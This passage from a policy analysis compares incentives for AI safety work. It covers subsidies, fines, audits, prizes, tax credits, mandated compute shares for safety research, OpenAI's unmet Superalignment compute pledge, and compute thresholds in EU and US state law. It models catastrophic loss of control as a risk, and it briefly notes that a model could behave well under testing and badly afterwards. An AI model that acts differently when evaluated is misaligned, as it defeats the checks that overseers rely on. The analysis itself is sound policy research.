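The safest outcome in the race model is close to a monopoly, so *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that safety tends to be higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage. Using a different model, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, similarly finds that risk rises with the number of competitors. Each developer decides how much of its compute to devote to making models more capable, and finishing earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize. In Gan's illustrative starting scenario, three companies race and the probability of a catastrophe is 75 per cent. It falls to 53 per cent with two companies and rises to 81 per cent with four. These figures are not estimates of the real risk.

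Neither model includes the harms of concentrated power. A company without serious rivals could overcharge its customers, put pressure on the government that created it, or use its systems for its own ends. The government would also lose much of its influence over the company, because it could hardly withdraw the subsidy and turn to another supplier. No one would be well placed to notice the monopolist's mistakes.

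Gan's scenario also includes a better option, a rule that holds all three companies to the same slow pace. This lowers the probability of a catastrophe to 6 per cent and leaves all three in business. A government that could enforce such a rule would not need to create a monopoly for safety.

### Support that depends on safety

A subsidy that can be spent only on safety avoids the main problem with cheap compute. If it leads both developers in the earlier example to double their safety compute and change nothing else, the chance that neither causes a disaster rises from 0.64 to about 0.72, whatever the value of θ.

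A subsidised developer that had planned to pay for the safety work itself may well move that money into performance. At θ = 1.5, the whole gain disappears if each developer also buys 59 per cent more performance compute. Safer development also gives developers less reason to fear racing. Gan tested what happens when each month of safety research yields 25 per cent more knowledge. If developers kept the same pace, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they respond by raising the share of their compute that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability falls only to 66 per cent and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

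Jensen's *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises a follow-up with Trager and Emery-Xu that compared more demanding conditions: a discount on safety inputs, a discount on all spending for developers who meet a certified level of safety, and a penalty for developers who fall short of that level. All three improved safety more than compute that developers could use as they liked. The certified discount and the penalty could be much more effective than the discount on safety inputs, in both safety and cost.

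A hypothetical example suggests why certification can produce more safety than subsidised compute. A developer plans to spend $100 million on safety and $900 million on performance. If the state offers safety compute at half price and the developer buys no more than it had planned, the state pays $50 million and gets no extra safety. If the state instead offers 5 per cent off all spending, on condition that the developer reaches a level of safety that costs $140 million, the discount is worth $52 million and the extra safety costs $40 million, so the developer accepts. But the discount gives it no reason to exceed the required level, and a company that would need to spend another $80 million to reach that level would decline.

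Unlike picking a company for its good reputation, this scheme makes the developer reach the required safety level after it receives the subsidy, and its rivals can qualify on the same terms. In the follow-up, however, the auditor judges spending plans, and somebody still has to work out how safe a plan will be in practice.

A penalty needs the same auditor but no public money. Jensen thinks developers might welcome it, because each may prefer a race in which everyone is careful but fear that a rival will cut corners. A penalty severe enough to deter the rival protects those who want to be careful.

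### Punishment and reward in a race

Whether penalties or rewards work better may depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which teams choose whether to take precautions. A careful team gives up some of its payoff and moves at speed 1. A reckless team avoids that loss and moves at a higher speed, s, but loses everything with probability p<sub>r</sub>. Over time, teams tend to copy those that do well.

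When the prize is very large, two thresholds matter for p<sub>r</sub>, the probability that a reckless team loses the prize through its recklessness. A reckless pair reaches the prize s times as fast as a careful pair, so the group is better off with precautions if p<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/s. But a reckless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so recklessness spreads unless p<sub>r</sub> exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If reckless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, every team would gain if all took precautions, but imitation leads teams to skip them.

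Han and colleagues then let careful teams give up some of their own speed to punish a reckless rival or reward another careful team. They could slow the rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, or help the other careful team with staff or knowledge. In the middle range of risk, punishment usually reduced recklessness at least as well as reward. Reward did better only when it slowed the giver a lot and helped the recipient much more.

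Below the lower threshold, punishment could slow innovation too much. In the model, recklessness is better for the group there, because the extra speed is worth more than the occasional loss. But if punishers gave up little and slowed reckless teams a lot, they gained an advantage and came to dominate anyway. Rewards did not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the level of risk is unknown, and penalties where it is clearly high.

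The advice to begin with rewards depends on a questionable assumption about disasters. In the model, a reckless team that causes a disaster loses its own winnings, but no one else is harmed. At a 20 per cent risk and 1.5 times the speed, a reckless pair expects 1.2 times the payoff of a careful pair, so slowing it down looks wasteful. If a disaster also did more harm to outsiders than the prize was worth, the careful pair would be better for society. Much of the supposed over-regulation may therefore not be excessive once harm to outsiders is counted.

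The incentives also come from other teams, not from a government. Teams that give rewards remain rare, because a careful team does better by accepting help and giving none. Public money would remove that problem. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) adds an outside institution to general games of cooperation. The institution can also punish those who punish others, because it may regard private punishment as vigilantism.

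### Fines, audits and subsidies in an ordinary market

Many AI product failures are less dramatic than the disasters in these race models. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot misinforms customers about cancelling a booking. In his model, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The firms bear the cost of accidents, while the provider earns fees from the firms. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the firms are identical, that access to AI does not drive any of them out of the market, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

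Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little because it has to bargain over fees and collects only part of the benefit its work brings to all the firms.

If the firms do some safety training themselves, the total amount behind each firm's product is:

(β · b · A / λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>

Here b is the cost of accidents that training can prevent, λ is the price of a unit of training, A is how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs, and β is how quickly accidents decline with training. Fines raise b and subsidies lower λ. At β = 1, a fine that doubles b and a subsidy that halves λ each increase safety training by about 41 per cent. Both achieve the same safety, but the fine reduces profits, while the subsidy raises them at the taxpayer's expense.

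In Tsoy's model, audits that enforce a minimum level of safety also work if the minimum is higher than what the companies would choose. They cost less public money than subsidies, but a very strict minimum may lead the firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market. The comparison therefore favours audits and fines, provided that inspectors can recognise an unsafe AI model, which Tsoy takes for granted by assuming perfect enforcement.

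A subsidy can also fail by going to the wrong company. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 40, so the firm adds 60. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 60, the firm adds only 40 and the total stays at 100. In this case the state should subsidise the firms, because a subsidy to the provider increases total safety only once the provider does all the safety work itself.

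Higher profits may have effects over a longer period than Tsoy's model covers. A subsidy can keep a weak developer in business or attract a new one, whereas a charge may drive a weak developer out. In Gan's scenario, an additional competitor makes every developer race harder, so a government could pay for better safety at each company and still make the race more dangerous.

### Proposals for paying developers

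Several writers have turned these ideas into proposals. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), from the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the European Union pay for safety breakthroughs. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a tax credit for developers. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests tax relief for customers and preferences in government purchasing, among other rewards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would protect developers from some lawsuits.

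| Proposal | Reward | Condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone payments (Rehse and Valet) | A sum based on a survey of developers | Being first to reach a safety milestone with a useful model | Testers who try to make the model misbehave |
| Tax credit (Americans for Responsible Innovation) | 25 per cent of qualifying spending | More safety spending than last year, published findings and a public safety policy | The Treasury and the tax service |
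| Usage credit (Arbel) | For example, 10 per cent of a customer's token bill | Buying a certified AI service | A safety certifier |
| AI Safety Charter (Arbel) | Priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, government data | Demonstrated leadership in safety | Not specified |
| Liability protection (Ball) | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Voluntary certification | Private bodies under government oversight |

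The milestone scheme pays for results, so developers can choose their own method. Rehse and Valet do not name a sum, but propose that the EU register interested developers and ask a random group of them for the smallest reward that would make them compete. To discourage exaggeration, the EU would also ask what they would pay for graphics chips, then offer each one chips at the price named by another developer who had asked for a similar reward. Developers who need large rewards probably have plans that use many chips, so a developer who exaggerates is likely to be offered an unattractive price. The method works only if developers understand it and do not collude. A prize also would not stop the winner from selling a less safe model alongside the safe one.

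Arbel's usage credit would reach foreign developers, because they would need the certificate for their American customers to receive the credit. He compares it to tax relief for efficient appliances, which led manufacturers in other countries to redesign their products. Purchasing preferences could have a similar effect without a new subsidy, since the government already buys AI. But their effectiveness depends on the test used to decide which products qualify. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a blueprint for federal AI regulation fails to state the prerequisites for its audits and its safety conditions for government purchases.

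Ball's reward costs the treasury nothing, but people harmed by misuse may lose the chance of compensation. It also relieves the developer of some of the external cost that a Pigouvian charge would make it pay. The exchange helps only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* instead proposes combining rewards with a penalty. Unsafe developers would have to return tax benefits, and the money would pay for public safety work.

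Public computing programmes could attach similar conditions to their support, but the safety provisions in the best-known ones mainly concern what the research is for. The pilot of the American National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, opened in 2024 with a call for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The British government promised its AI Safety Institute priority access to the country's AI Research Resource. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to support safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI. None of these provisions rewards a commercial developer for testing its models more thoroughly or delaying a risky release.

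The EU's AI Factories also widen access to compute, but Rehse and Valet found in 2024 that the factories did not focus on safety. A safety condition in such programmes would mostly affect universities and small companies, because the largest developers have far more compute of their own and could decline the offer.

### Would developers have done the work anyway?

A subsidy wastes money when it pays for safety work that a developer had already planned. The tax credit guards against this by requiring more spending than in the previous year. Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million. If the credit covers only the increase, the state pays $10 million. If it covers all safety spending once the developer exceeds the previous year's total, the state pays $35 million, most of it for spending that only matches last year's. The proposal's wording allows either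 reading.

Another weakness of a credit for the increase alone is that it gives little incentive to a developer whose safety budget keeps growing. An extra dollar of spending earns 25 cents this year, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. The developer gains only by getting the money a year earlier, which is worth a little over 2 cents at an interest rate of 10 per cent. A baseline fixed for several years would preserve more of the incentive, but the state would then pay for more of the growth that would have happened anyway.

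With a prize, the state avoids paying for plans, but it may still pay for a result that the market would soon have produced. Rehse and Valet give factual accuracy as a possible milestone. Developers already have a commercial reason to improve accuracy because customers want it. A prize would add more where customers gain little from the improvement, such as preventing a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

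### Rewarding what is easiest to measure

Developers who want a reward will concentrate on whatever the authority measures. If a test looks for forbidden words, to use Rehse and Valet's example, a developer could train its model to avoid those words while still giving dangerous answers. Rehse and Valet propose having several independent groups attack the model in different ways, because a developer would find it harder to prepare for all of them. They would also check the model's general usefulness, since a model that refuses every request would be perfectly safe but useless.

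This makes cheating harder, but it works best for failures that testers can provoke quickly. A model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards could still win the prize. Arbel also notes that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. A reward based on those scores could therefore pay developers for building more powerful models.

Tax credits reward spending, so their effect on safety depends on what counts as safety research. The American proposal covers eight areas, including privacy, fairness, collaboration between people and AI, and protection against attacks. A developer could claim the credit for collaboration work that mainly improves its product, and do nothing about catastrophic risks. The tax service can check invoices but is poorly placed to judge whether the work improves safety, although it could consult other agencies. Americans for Responsible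 Innovation (2026) has since proposed a broader framework with binding standards and government examiners, in which the government has the final say on whether a developer complies.

Arbel thinks developers would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because they already have plenty of money for capability research and would risk their reputation. But relabelling existing work is usually cheaper than starting new work, so a credit too small to make relabelling worthwhile may also be too small to change which projects a company chooses. He also recommends medals and public rankings, which he considers hard to win by deception. However, a ranking needs a measure, as a tax credit does, and a company that values the prestige will optimize for that measure.

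### Are the sums too small?

Although a large developer may hardly notice a few million dollars, Arbel argues that a subsidy does not have to be large compared with the company's revenue, because it only has to influence how the company uses its next team of engineers or cluster of chips. He cites the US tax credit for rare-disease drugs, which went to an industry that already had ample money but had neglected patients with those diseases.

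His argument is sound when the developer is close to doing the safety work anyway. In the earlier example, a month of testing cost the developer $6 million more than it saved. A subsidy slightly larger than that would lead it to run the tests, whether its annual revenue was $100 million or $50 billion. The tests would spare other people $20 million of expected harm.

The same subsidy would fail if the month's delay also cost the company $500 million in sales, or allowed a rival to take the lead. The state would then have to pay more than $506 million to prevent $20 million of harm to others. The payment could be worthwhile if the expected harm were several billion dollars, but a credit for researchers and chips would still cover only a small part of the developer's loss. The state would have to tie a reward of that size to the delay itself, or all the leading developers would have to wait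 together so that none fell behind.

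## Can a formula decide how much compute goes to safety research?

If every leading developer had to devote the same share of its compute to safety research, none would fall behind the others by doing so, and the state would not have to pay anyone to wait. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, proposes such a rule for the United States. The group wrote the paper in about a week and calls it tentative, but it is detailed enough to show what a formula would have to specify.

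### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Under the proposal, a developer would have to use at least, say, 70 per cent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, which makes models more powerful. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down the period in which AI systems take over AI research, which it expects to bring very rapid change and a high risk of losing control. Most of the slowdown would come from the customer minimum, which still lets companies earn money from their chips. A customer minimum of 100 per cent would amount to a pause on developing better models.

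A developer could get around the customer minimum by selling computing time to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buying that data. Developers would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on records of their customers' use. Auditors with roughly the same access as a senior employee would check that the customers were real.

A binding share is close to a direct rule, although the developer still chooses how much compute to buy in total and which safety research to support. It may do that research itself or donate the compute to outside non-profit groups. If the shares are 70 per cent for customers, 25 for safety and 5 for capability research, every unit of capability research requires 14 units for customers and 5 for safety. A developer that wants to do more capability research has to find more customers first. The rule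 therefore works like a high fee on capability research alone, whereas a uniform compute charge makes all three activities more expensive.

Because the minimums are fractions of a growing total, their effect on capability research fades. Suppose a developer has to cut capability research from 50 to 5 per cent of its compute, and its total compute doubles every six months. After about 20 months, the 5 per cent will equal the original 50 per cent in absolute terms. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure how capable the models are becoming and adjust the minimums, so somebody would have to keep choosing the numbers in the formula.

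The group also concedes that constant shares cause most of their delay while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer the delay later, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with safety research. It would ultimately rather limit each developer's risk directly, for instance to a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. Compute shares have one political advantage over a risk limit. A government that dislikes a company can pressure a risk assessor, but it would find it harder to dispute a record of chip use.

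### Moving resources after a warning

In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes such a shift of resources as a contingency plan. The government would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If developers crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff out of this research. The resources could go to serving customers, developing new applications, safety research, or defending society against threats such as cyberattacks and epidemics.

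IFP gives no percentages. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, to draft guidelines on the right split between capability research and work on controlling AI, and on how to move the resources without bankrupting the companies. Even with those guidelines, crossing the threshold would only lead the government to consider a reallocation. IFP does not think today's level of automation justifies one.

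This plan leaves developers much more freedom than minimum shares do, and it has few downsides if the danger never appears. This matters to IFP because slower AI progress could also mean slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. Some of its suggested measures are ordinary incentives. For example, the Center could sign contracts with developers to subsidise compute for their safety teams.

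The approach is weakest when the threshold is crossed, because officials would have to notice the crossing and agree on what it meant, and companies would have to reassign people and chips while their research was speeding up. The AI Futures Project fears that a government which plans to wait may change its mind, or agree only after models have passed more dangerous milestones. It therefore wants to test a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent now. IFP would like companies to publish how they divide their compute, but it opposes a legal duty to do so. Without those figures, outsiders could not tell whether a company had moved any compute to safety research.

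### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised to dedicate 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem. It planned to use this compute over four years and expected many teams to contribute, although the new team was its main bet.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it, following the resignations of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in May 2024. The remaining staff, about 25 people, were reassigned. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) cited six unnamed people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team's compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter,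 and they routinely refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

According to Tech Brew, a business newsletter, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1 or 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. The main evidence that the company broke its promise comes from anonymous sources, but there are several of them, and their account fits what Leike said under his own name.

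The pledge's wording would have made a breach hard to prove in any case. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The team might expect 20 units in each of the four years, or 5 units a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of its compute in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could have shown a breach before the summer of 2026, two years after the team ceased to exist.

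The pledge also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total had since grown to 300 units, 5 units a year would be less than 2 per cent of it. Even a share as small as the one the New Yorker reported could then satisfy the loosest reading of the promise, depending on which total the percentage refers to. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work elsewhere in the company. It specified a total and a period, but not how much compute was due each year. A law would need to specify the yearly amount and the kinds of work that count, and give someone outside the company the right to see the records.

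### A third of the budget

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for a larger commitment of at least a third of AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries and data as well as chips, so a company could meet this target by hiring people without moving any compute to safety research.

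Even if money and compute were divided in the same way, a third of research would differ from a quarter of all compute. A developer with 100 units of compute might use 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 to serve customers. Safety research would then get 5 per cent of all compute, or about 9 per cent of the 55 units used for research. It would need about 18 units to reach a third of research compute and 25 to reach a quarter of all compute. The developer could also make the one-third target easier to reach by doing less research, because the target is a share of the research total.

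Few figures show how much compute developers use for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026, based on staff's best efforts to label that week's work. If that week was typical, Anthropic would need to increase safety's share more than fivefold to reach a third.

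### Who gives up the compute?

A larger share of compute for safety research must come from another use. In a single-author working paper from November 2026, Gan asks whether to take it from customers or from capability research. The paper is a companion to the model of racing developers discussed earlier, but it has a single developer facing a regulator that can observe and enforce every allocation.

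The developer begins by using 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. At this split, the developer takes 18 months to go from an AI that can do all its programming to one that beats the best human experts at nearly everything. Its total compute doubles every six months. In the main scenario, the developer has a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of its AI during those 18 months. If it still has control when they end, the danger is over.

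Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger at every later date by e<sup>−S</sup>. At the starting share, this halves the danger after about eight months. More compute speeds up the learning, with diminishing returns. If s is the safety share in per cent, the speed relative to the start is:

½ + ½ · √(s / 5)

The first half is learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what the company finds out from models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 20 per cent speeds learning up by half.

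At each moment, the danger has two parts:

hazard = (risk per month at this level + risk per step up × speed of progress) · e<sup>−S</sup>

The first part grows with the time the developer spends at a given level of capability. The second depends only on how far capability rises. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>.

Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get but doesn't delay any new capability. Taking it from capability research slows progress, though less than proportionally. Halving the research share cuts the speed by 29 per cent at first, but delays the end of the period by only about four months because total compute keeps growing. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous step, but it also keeps the developer at each level of danger for longer and makes customers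 wait for better models.

Gan compares the two sources starting from an allocation in which customers have already given up about 10 percentage points of compute, leaving safety with 14.8 per cent and customers with 35.2 per cent. From there, taking another unit of compute from capability research removes 25 per cent more hazard than taking it from customers. Whether it also means giving up less depends on what happens after the developer has finished and no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its compute.

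If customers can use all the freed compute at once, their share jumps to 95 per cent, and every month of delay postpones that gain. Taking compute from capability research then removes 0.062 of hazard per unit of service that customers lose, compared with 0.084 when the compute comes directly from customers. But the freed chips may be poorly suited to serving customers. If customers can use none of them and stay at 45 per cent, a delay deprives them of much less service, and taking compute from capability research removes 0.111 of hazard per unit of lost service. The two sources break even when customers could use 63.5 per cent of the compute afterwards. If they could use more, taking compute from them sacrifices less service for the same reduction in hazard, but if they could use less, capability research should contribute too.

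In the main scenario, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their services over the 18 months. This is enough to remove more than a fifth of their compute, because the last units of compute add less value in the model than the first. If safety research gets a constant 14.8 per cent of all compute, the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If its share instead starts above a third and gradually falls back to 5 per cent by the time the developer is halfway to the endpoint, the probability falls to 51 per cent. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the second rule lowers it to 14 per cent.

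### What the numbers depend on

These probabilities come from a scenario with assumed risks, and Gan says explicitly that they are not estimates. The falls from 75 to 51 per cent and from 25 to 14 per cent are the same result, because in both H drops by about 49 per cent from a starting risk that Gan assumed. The 75 per cent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and stressed its uncertainty.

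The fall of 49 per cent also depends on an assumption about how much safety research achieves. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, again taking a number from the AI Futures Project's example. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the risk at the starting split is 97.9 per cent, and moving a lot of compute to safety, for a constant share of about 14.5 per cent, lowers it only to 96.8. Gan also used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output. A second team has good reason to repeat the work before a ministry relies on it.

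Whether the compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research is also sensitive to the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, instead of 50, it should give up the compute no matter how much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may be in this position. At least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that its extra safety work should come from slower capability research. But the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could still be below 64 per cent. Once the permitted loss of services exceeds about 30 per cent, customers have so little compute left that capability research becomes the better source, even if customers could use all the available compute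 later.

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about timing. In Gan's model, early safety work is valuable because it protects everything that follows, and when slowing capability research is worthwhile, most of the slowing comes early. The AI Futures Project wants progress to be slowest near the end. They disagree largely because they expect different things of stronger models. Gan's main scenario holds the productivity of safety research constant. In his model, compute for safety research should rise relative to compute for customers only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the period. The AI Futures Project expects advanced AI to make each late month of safety research much more valuable. Nobody has measured how quickly that productivity rises, so a legislature would have to guess whether to put the largest safety share at the beginning or the end.

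### Telling safety research from capability research

Reserving a share of compute for safety research also requires a definition of safety research, and much of the work that could qualify also improves products. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something harmful, and customers will pay more for it. Methods for finding out why a model makes mistakes help engineers build better models. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two. The company also knows far more than the regulator about what each project is for.

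Cloud providers can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they can't tell from this whether the work is about safety, because a safety experiment and a product experiment may use the same chips in the same way. AI developers' own records are little help so far. Anthropic describes its compute in its stock-market filing, quoted by Gan, as one pool that it plans as a whole rather than by individual workload.

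Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and reports 5 of them as safety research. A new law requires 20. The developer's existing projects include 6 units spent on making its chatbot follow instructions, 4 on reducing errors in its programming assistant, and 3 on filters that its business customers had already demanded. It relabels these 13 units as safety research and adds 2 units of new work.

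| Units of compute | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Work already reported as safety research | 5 | 5 |
| Existing product work with a new label | 0 | 13 |
| New safety work | 0 | 2 |
| Reported safety share | 5 per cent | 20 per cent |

The reported share has risen by 15 points, but only 2 of them are new work. Under Gan's formula, a real increase from 5 to 20 per cent would speed up safety learning by half, whereas an increase from 5 to 7 per cent speeds it up by about 9 per cent. The developer has not necessarily lied, because each of the 13 units may have some connection with safety. This is one form of symbolic compliance, and the developer gives up only 2 units of other work to achieve it.

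Genuine safety research can also make models more capable. When Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute adds a fifth as much to capability as a unit of capability compute, the best rule changes considerably. A regulator unaware of this side effect would choose a rule that leaves the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed regulator could. Not knowing how productive safety research was raised the risk very little by comparison, at least among the constant shares Gan tested. It would therefore be useful for auditors to estimate how much each large project contributes to capability, even if the project is labeled correctly.

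### Audits, publication and agreed definitions

Auditors could catch the crudest evasion, such as a product training run recorded as a safety experiment, but they would need to see job records and code and talk to the staff who ran the experiments. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, but it would prefer auditors inside the company. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord does not commit them to an audit of how they divide their compute. As Gan points out, it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

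An audit works less well on the 13 relabelled units in the example. The auditor would find that the chatbot project took place, used 6 units and made the chatbot somewhat safer. Whether the project counts as safety research is then a matter of opinion, and the company will be better informed than the auditor. One version of the AI Futures Project's plan tries to deal with this by having auditors estimate how much the company's main models would gain from the results, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. An estimate suits mixed projects better than a yes-or-no decision, but it gives companies another number to dispute.

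The AI Futures Project prefers a duty to publish, because it gives developers a reason to classify their own work honestly. A developer would have to publish all the results of the work it did with its safety compute, along with nearly all the code. If it counted the 4 units of work on its programming assistant as safety research, its competitors could copy the improvements for free. It would do better to keep that project outside the safety share and find other work to fill the gap. The auditor would mainly check that the developer had published what it should, which is much easier than judging its motives.

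Publication also has drawbacks. A company that wants to protect its best methods may run its public safety experiments on old models with old code, and the results may not apply well to its newest systems. Some findings, such as a reliable way to defeat a model's safeguards, would help criminals. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals how a model is built, and let researchers ask the auditors for others. It would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research, and move towards 25 per cent only if the results were good.

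Publication does not guarantee useful work either. A company could fill its quota with thousands of repetitive tests that nobody wants to copy. It could also give its safety researchers its oldest chips, as OpenAI reportedly did, if the law counted chip-hours. Counting operations instead would remove that advantage, because older chips perform fewer operations per hour.

An agreed definition could settle some disputes in advance. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes the list of eight fields in the American tax-credit proposal as expansive. Under a list that broad, all 13 relabelled units would probably qualify. A narrow list, such as one limited to work on keeping control of advanced systems, would exclude most of them. It would also exclude valuable research that nobody had thought of when the agency wrote the list, so the agency would have to revise it often.

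Whatever the definition, the regulator should also apply it to the years before the law. In the example, the developer's safety share under the broad definition was already 18 per cent before the law, so the increase is 2 points, not 15. The tax credit is based on the change from the previous year, so it works only if the company counts both years the same way. If each unit costs $10 million, a 25 per cent credit on the increase would pay the developer $37.5 million with the old figure for the earlier year, and $5 million with the corrected one.

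The correction does not help with a fixed minimum, because the developer still reaches 20 per cent under the broad definition. To get 15 points of new work, the law would have to require 33 per cent from this company and a different figure from every other company, based on its earlier safety work. That would punish developers who already did a lot of safety work, because they would have to add 15 points to a higher starting level. A common minimum with a narrow definition is fairer to them, but it depends on the agency choosing the right definition.

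Donated compute avoids much of the dispute over labels. If the developer in the example gave 15 units to independent safety groups, it could not use that compute to improve its programming assistant, and the auditor would only need to confirm that the groups were independent and had received it. The groups would still need access to the developer's newest models to study the systems that matter most. A non-profit with ten researchers would also probably leave most of a large company's 15 units idle.

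## How do developers respond to a compute threshold?

A required safety share, charge or licence must specify which developers it covers. Several AI laws do this with a compute threshold, which leaves out university groups and small companies. A developer can estimate before training whether its model will exceed the threshold, so it can also plan to stay below it and avoid the extra cost.

### The lines in current law

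Under the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it is just as capable, and a company above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception. The presumption is in the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, which came into force on 2 August 2025.

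California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only the large ones must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

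New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In practice the law covers a handful of companies. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them.

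| Law | Who faces the main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million of annual revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act 2.0 | Frontier developers that spent over $1 billion on development in three years | Proposed |

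Congress could still override the state laws. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a June 2026 draft that used the 10<sup>26</sup> and $500 million thresholds and would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. In July, its two sponsors backed another bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose duties vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One of the sponsors is now reworking it, and the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

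### New York's change from compute cost to revenue

New York's legislature originally defined large developers by how much they spent on compute. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. A company became a large developer once it had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. To calculate the cost, it had to price the final training run at average American cloud rates on the day training began, even if it owned its chips.

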